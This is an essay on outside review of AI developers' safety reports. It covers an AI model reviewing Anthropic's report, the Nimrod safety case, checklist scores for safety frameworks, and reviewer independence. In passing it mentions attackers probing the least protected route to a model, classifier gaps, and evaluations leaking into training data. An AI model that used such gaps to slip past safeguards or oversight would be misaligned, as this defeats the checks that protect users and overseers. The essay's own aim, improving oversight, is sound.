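For its August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase. It asked the model whether the draft misrepresented or omitted what the company knew, or redacted too much. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model first disclosed its conflict of interest, writing "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models", and found the section it had reviewed candid and largely faithful.

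It made three criticisms, which Anthropic published:

- One section was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about model alignment, although an abstracted account could have been published.

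Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating for misaligned models. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway.

The review's criticisms are specific and unflattering, which counts in its favour. An AI reviewer can also read far more internal material in half an hour than a person could in a month. But Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what to publish, and any blind spot that Mythos 5 shares with the models being assessed would also affect the review. Zvi notes that the redacted incident might be worse than those Anthropic disclosed, and no outsider can tell from Claude's description.

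A developer could measure how well a reviewer such as Claude finds errors by planting some in a draft. If Claude found 18 of 20 planted omissions, readers would have some reason to trust it on omissions of that kind. Someone outside the company should devise the planted errors and include a few that would embarrass the developer.

### The Trust's unused power

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could make a reviewer more independent. It can request outside reviews and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and the company must brief it regularly. These powers date from 29 April 2026, after METR had finished its work on the February report, so that review did not result from them.

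The Trust did not request a review of the August report, though it had an obvious reason to, since Anthropic was correcting its earlier misuse rating. The Next Web lists an outside review first among the things that would settle doubts about the report. Even if the Trust does request a review, Anthropic will still choose the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval. It would be better for the Trust to propose them itself.

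### The Nimrod safety case

Older industries have found that a long, formal assessment can fail to make anything safer. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished a safety case for the fleet not long before. The Nimrod Review, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the British government, concluded that a careful safety case could have prevented the accident.

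Haddon-Cave found that the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. The safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but its customer, the Ministry of Defence, believed the work was complete. QinetiQ, the company hired as independent adviser, supported the result without properly reading BAE's reports.

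An AI developer that has detected few attacks may assume its safeguards work, as the Nimrod team assumed its aircraft was safe. The reviewer should count the threats whose analysis ends with a promise of further work, and check that the rating allows for them. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written by people who knew the aircraft. Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, and the engineers who control Anthropic's classifier settings would probably have known more about the feedback platforms than whoever wrote the misuse chapter.

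Other parts of the comparison are weaker. An aircraft's design changes slowly and its fuel leaks don't involve an adversary, whereas an AI developer may replace its classifiers several times a year while attackers adapt to them and look for the least protected route to the model. Even an excellent safety case therefore goes out of date much sooner. However, a reviewer can send a test phrase along every route to a model in an afternoon, which is far easier than inspecting every pipe in a fleet of old aircraft.

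### Scores and checklists

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%.

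Nearly all the companies were weakest in the same areas. They generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, named no capability level at which they would pause development, and had no systematic way to look for unknown risks. The last weakness is the most relevant to Anthropic's gap, which was an ordinary kind of unknown risk.

A low score is good evidence that a framework omits things other industries consider basic. It is weaker evidence that the company is unsafe, because a developer might do these things without describing them. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Murray has worked on quantitative models of AI risk, and readers who distrust such numbers would give less weight to the missing limits. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

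The more serious objection is that checklists give credit for documentation. A company can gain marks by writing that it inventories every access route, even if the inventory is wrong. If regulators or customers relied on the scores, developers would have a reason to improve their documentation before their safeguards.

Checklists are useful as a starting point because a written promise gives whistleblowers and auditors something to compare with reality, and because reviewers without a list tend to examine whatever the developer chose to discuss. Relying on a checklist is much less dangerous if its items are tests that can fail. For example, checking whether the classifier blocked the test phrase on every access route this month requires someone to send the phrase, whereas a developer can show that it has documented those routes by producing a document. The reviewer should also spend part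 of the time on questions that aren't on the list, since the developer will have prepared for the ones that are.

### Independence, competence and who pays

METR's agreement with Anthropic let the company check the R&D review for sensitive information before publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions. It could also have vetoed publication, because the two organisations were still piloting the process, but it didn't. METR wants future agreements to let the company request only redactions. This change is important because readers cannot know how many critical reviews a developer has blocked if it can block them silently. In this case, METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if it never appeared.

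A reviewer paid by the developer may hope to be hired again, and Illinois's ban on fees that depend on an audit's result doesn't remove that hope. A regulator could instead collect a fee from every developer and assign the reviewers, or a body such as the Trust could choose them for a fixed term. Under either arrangement, reviewers would still need the developer to cooperate in giving them access.

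In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ failed to scrutinise BAE Systems' work even though it was working for the Ministry of Defence and not for BAE, so having someone other than the developer pay the reviewer is not enough. A reviewer also needs enough time, the right skills and a clear duty to object. For a misuse assessment, those skills include biology or cybersecurity, experience in attacking safeguards, and enough knowledge of the developer's systems to trace a request from a user's account to the model. Few people have all of these, so a review team should state which claims nobody on it was qualified to check.
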